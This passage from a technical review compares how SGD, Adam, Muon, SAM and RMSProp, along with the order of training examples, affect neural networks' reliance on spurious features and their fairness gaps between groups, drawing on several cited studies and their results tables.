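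When the pixel was faint, SGD had higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without it, but the ranking reversed when the pixel was intense. The researchers' explanation, which matches the two-weight table, is that a preference for the dominant feature favours the shape until the pixel is intense enough to become dominant itself. Adam also did worse than SGD in the default setting.

In another version, 5% or 10% of the training images lacked the pixel. All three optimisers then reached almost perfect peak accuracy on digits without it, so these exceptions removed most of the harm on that test. The reversal remained when shape and pixel conflicted.

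Whether SGD or Muon had trained the network, a new linear classifier fitted to the last hidden layer could identify both the shape and the pixel perfectly. The networks differed in how much weight their final decisions gave to each feature, much as in the Waterbirds networks whose last layer Kirichenko and colleagues replaced.

The experiment is a good but imperfect test of the optimiser. The researchers chose the best learning rate for each method from a sweep. They compared peak accuracies instead of accuracies at the same training loss, so a slow method does not look bad just because its training is unfinished. But a developer could find that peak only with test images that lack the spurious pixel. The Muon runs also used weight decay, which the paper does not list for SGD, and Adam for some of the parameters.

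A second experiment in the same paper meets the equal-progress requirement. A linear network had to translate between seven input sources and seven output sources, but training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings. SGD and spectral gradient descent both drove the training loss almost to zero. Only the SGD network handled the unseen pairings correctly, because it had found one rule common to all sources, while the spectral one had memorised each training pairing. Neither the training data nor incomplete training explains this difference. SGD had a similar advantage in small transformers, but it disappeared when the researchers added standard components such as layer normalisation.

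### Adam and simple features

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that Adam resists simplicity bias and SGD does not. Their theory uses two-dimensional data in which one class forms a single cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one high and one low. The best boundary bends around the single cluster, but a straight vertical line also separates the classes fairly well.

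For a network with one hidden layer, gradient flow provably turns every neuron towards the horizontal axis, which produces the straight line. Adam without its running averages, which moves every weight by the same amount, turns some neurons towards the diagonals, which produces a bent boundary. Under further conditions on the clusters, a bent boundary of this kind provably makes fewer errors than the straight line.

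This result meets the baseline test for attributing the effect to the training procedure. The calculation uses the whole population, the network can represent the better boundary, and the optimal classifier is known. Slow training can't explain the result either, because the theorems describe the directions the neurons approach after unlimited training. But the theorems assume a loss under which every example keeps equal weight in the gradient throughout training, unlike the logistic loss. The effect was also small in practice. When networks were trained on 5,000 examples with an ordinary loss and reached similar training loss, Adam was 0.32 percentage points more accurate, or about 0.6 when the clusters were closer together.

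The differences were much larger on data with a spurious feature:

| Task | Measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit with a coloured patch | Accuracy when the patch colours are swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit above a picture of a car or truck | Worst-group accuracy | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Digit above a picture of a car or truck | Worst-group accuracy after refitting the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
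| Artificial true-or-false features | Test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Artificial true-or-false features | Correlation with the core feature after refitting | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Artificial true-or-false features | Correlation with the spurious feature after refitting | 0.78 | 0.36 |

In the second task, the vehicle matched the class in every training image, and the digit matched it in 95% of them. Adam improved the worst group's accuracy, but the network still misclassified about 86% of that group. Refitting the last layer helped far more than changing the optimiser, although it needed data with balanced groups.

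The artificial features are the strongest evidence, because Vasudeva and colleagues compared the optimisers at the lowest training loss that both could reach. The spurious feature was a single input, and the core feature was a function of eight. They do not describe matching the training loss for the coloured patch or the vehicles, so some of those gaps could reflect how far each network's training had progressed. They also found that Adam gave significantly higher worst-group accuracy and slightly higher average accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets.

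These results may be consistent with the faint-pixel result. A coloured patch of four pixels, or a digit next to a photograph of a truck, is easy to learn, and equalising updates should help when the spurious feature dominates. The single pixel at its default intensity was apparently weaker than the digit's shape. Neither paper measures feature strength before training, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

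### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The earlier paper *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (Springer, Nagarajan and Raghunathan, 2024) found that a different update rule, SAM, could improve what a network learns about neglected features. It attributes the improvement to two effects of SAM's uphill step.

The uphill step makes the examples' influence more equal. Suppose it lowers the margins of two examples from 3 and 0 to 2 and −1. With the logistic loss, the harder example has 10.5 times the influence of the easier one before the step and 6.1 times after it. Examples that the network already classifies by an easy feature therefore keep more influence, so the network can still learn the harder feature from them, which counteracts gradient starvation.

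SAM also slows further learning of features the network has already learned well. The gradient that reaches a feature's earlier layers is proportional to the weight the last layer gives that feature. SAM's uphill step temporarily reduces that weight most for features with a strong response, which lowers their effective step size.

Springer and colleagues measured feature quality by fitting a new linear classifier to the network's last hidden layer, using data in which the two features were uncorrelated. The table shows the resulting error rates.

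| Dataset | Harder feature | Harder feature, SGD | Harder feature, SAM | Easier feature, SGD | Easier feature, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Sex | 20.9% | 15.1% | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| Waterbirds | Background | 21.8% | 19.7% | 11.7% | 7.8% |
| Digits with CIFAR pictures | CIFAR picture | 12.7% | 10.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Digits with clothing | Clothing | 11.6% | 10.5% | 5.8% | 0.3% |

The improvement on the harder feature was clear for CelebA and the CIFAR pictures. For Waterbirds and clothing, it was about as large as the variation between the four runs. The researchers tuned the learning rate for both methods and ρ for SAM, but they did not match the training loss between the two methods. SAM's ordinary test error was also slightly lower on all four datasets, so part of the gain may come from a better overall fit.

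Better features do not necessarily make a classifier fairer. Springer and colleagues call a feature hard if the network trained with SGD represents it less well. In CelebA and Waterbirds, the hard features are sex and background, which are usually treated as the spurious ones. SAM improved the network's representation of the core feature too, but the error rates do not show how a classifier would weigh the two features without a refitted last layer. SAM also partly changes what training minimises, because it looks for parameter values around which the loss stays low.

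### Gaps between demographic groups

Experiments on demographic groups give mixed results. *Some Optimizers are More Equal* (2025) found that Adam and RMSProp gave fairer results than SGD on CelebA, FairFace and MS-COCO, with similar test accuracy. The study tuned the learning rates but did not check whether the models had reached the same training loss.

One theorem in the paper supports RMSProp as the fairer optimiser, but less strongly than it may seem. It shows that when the groups are imbalanced, SGD and RMSProp both settle around the same biased point. RMSProp is more likely to land near a fair solution because its solutions are more spread out around that point.

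Suppose the fair value of a parameter is 0 and solutions are normally distributed around a biased value of 1. If the wider spread raises the standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.5 without changing the average, the chance of landing within 0.2 of the fair value rises from 0.4% to 4.7%. But the chance of landing above 1.8, where the bias is nearly twice as large, also rises, from 0.4% to 5.5%. A larger step size would usually spread out SGD's solutions as well, so the comparison depends on the learning rate chosen for each optimiser.

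Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, found that neither SGD nor Adam was consistently better. When classifiers were trained to recognise wavy hair on CelebA, SGD gave higher accuracy and smaller gaps between men and women than Adam. Adam did better on Fitz17k, a dataset of skin images grouped into light and dark skin. Across seven image datasets, the choice of optimiser and its learning rate clearly affected fairness. Tan, Hu and Zhang warn that fixed settings can make one method look fairer than another merely because it was better tuned. Most methods designed for fairness did not significantly outperform carefully tuned ordinary training.

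An optimiser's settings may matter as much as the choice of optimiser. *On the Role of Implicit Regularization of Stochastic Gradient Descent* reports that SGD relied less on spurious features with larger learning rates and smaller batches, without losing accuracy. The paper attributes this to a form of implicit regularisation that both changes strengthen. Tan and colleagues also found that the learning rate mattered, but batch size had less effect on the gaps they measured.

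### The order of the examples

Even the order in which SGD processes the examples can change a gap between groups. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 units on a US census income task. They measured average odds, the mean of the gaps between women and men in true positive rate and false positive rate.

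Researchers trained 50 networks in each of three conditions. When both the starting weights and the order of the examples varied, average odds differed widely between runs. Varying only the order produced an equally large spread, while varying only the starting weights produced a much smaller one. The average odds of runs that shared an order rose and fell together from epoch to epoch, with an average correlation of about 0.94. In all three conditions, overall performance varied far less than average odds.

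The gap also changed substantially between consecutive epochs of the same run, long after overall accuracy had settled. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to the network's greater uncertainty about under-represented groups. Its predictions for these groups change more easily, so the latest updates affect their error rates most.

Choosing the order of the training examples gives some control over the gap. A single epoch in a suitable order could make a trained model fairer, with results comparable to those of established bias-reduction methods and little effect on overall performance. Someone with bad intentions could use another order to widen the gap, even in a model trained with a method meant to prevent bias. The data, network, loss and optimiser were all the same, so the order of the updates caused the change.

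Random ordering is different because nothing makes it favour the same group every time. It mainly adds noise, so a difference between one Adam run and one SGD run could come from the order of the last few hundred batches. Running each optimiser many times is the safest remedy but can take a lot of compute, so Ganesh and colleagues propose estimating the variation between runs from the variation across the later epochs of one run.
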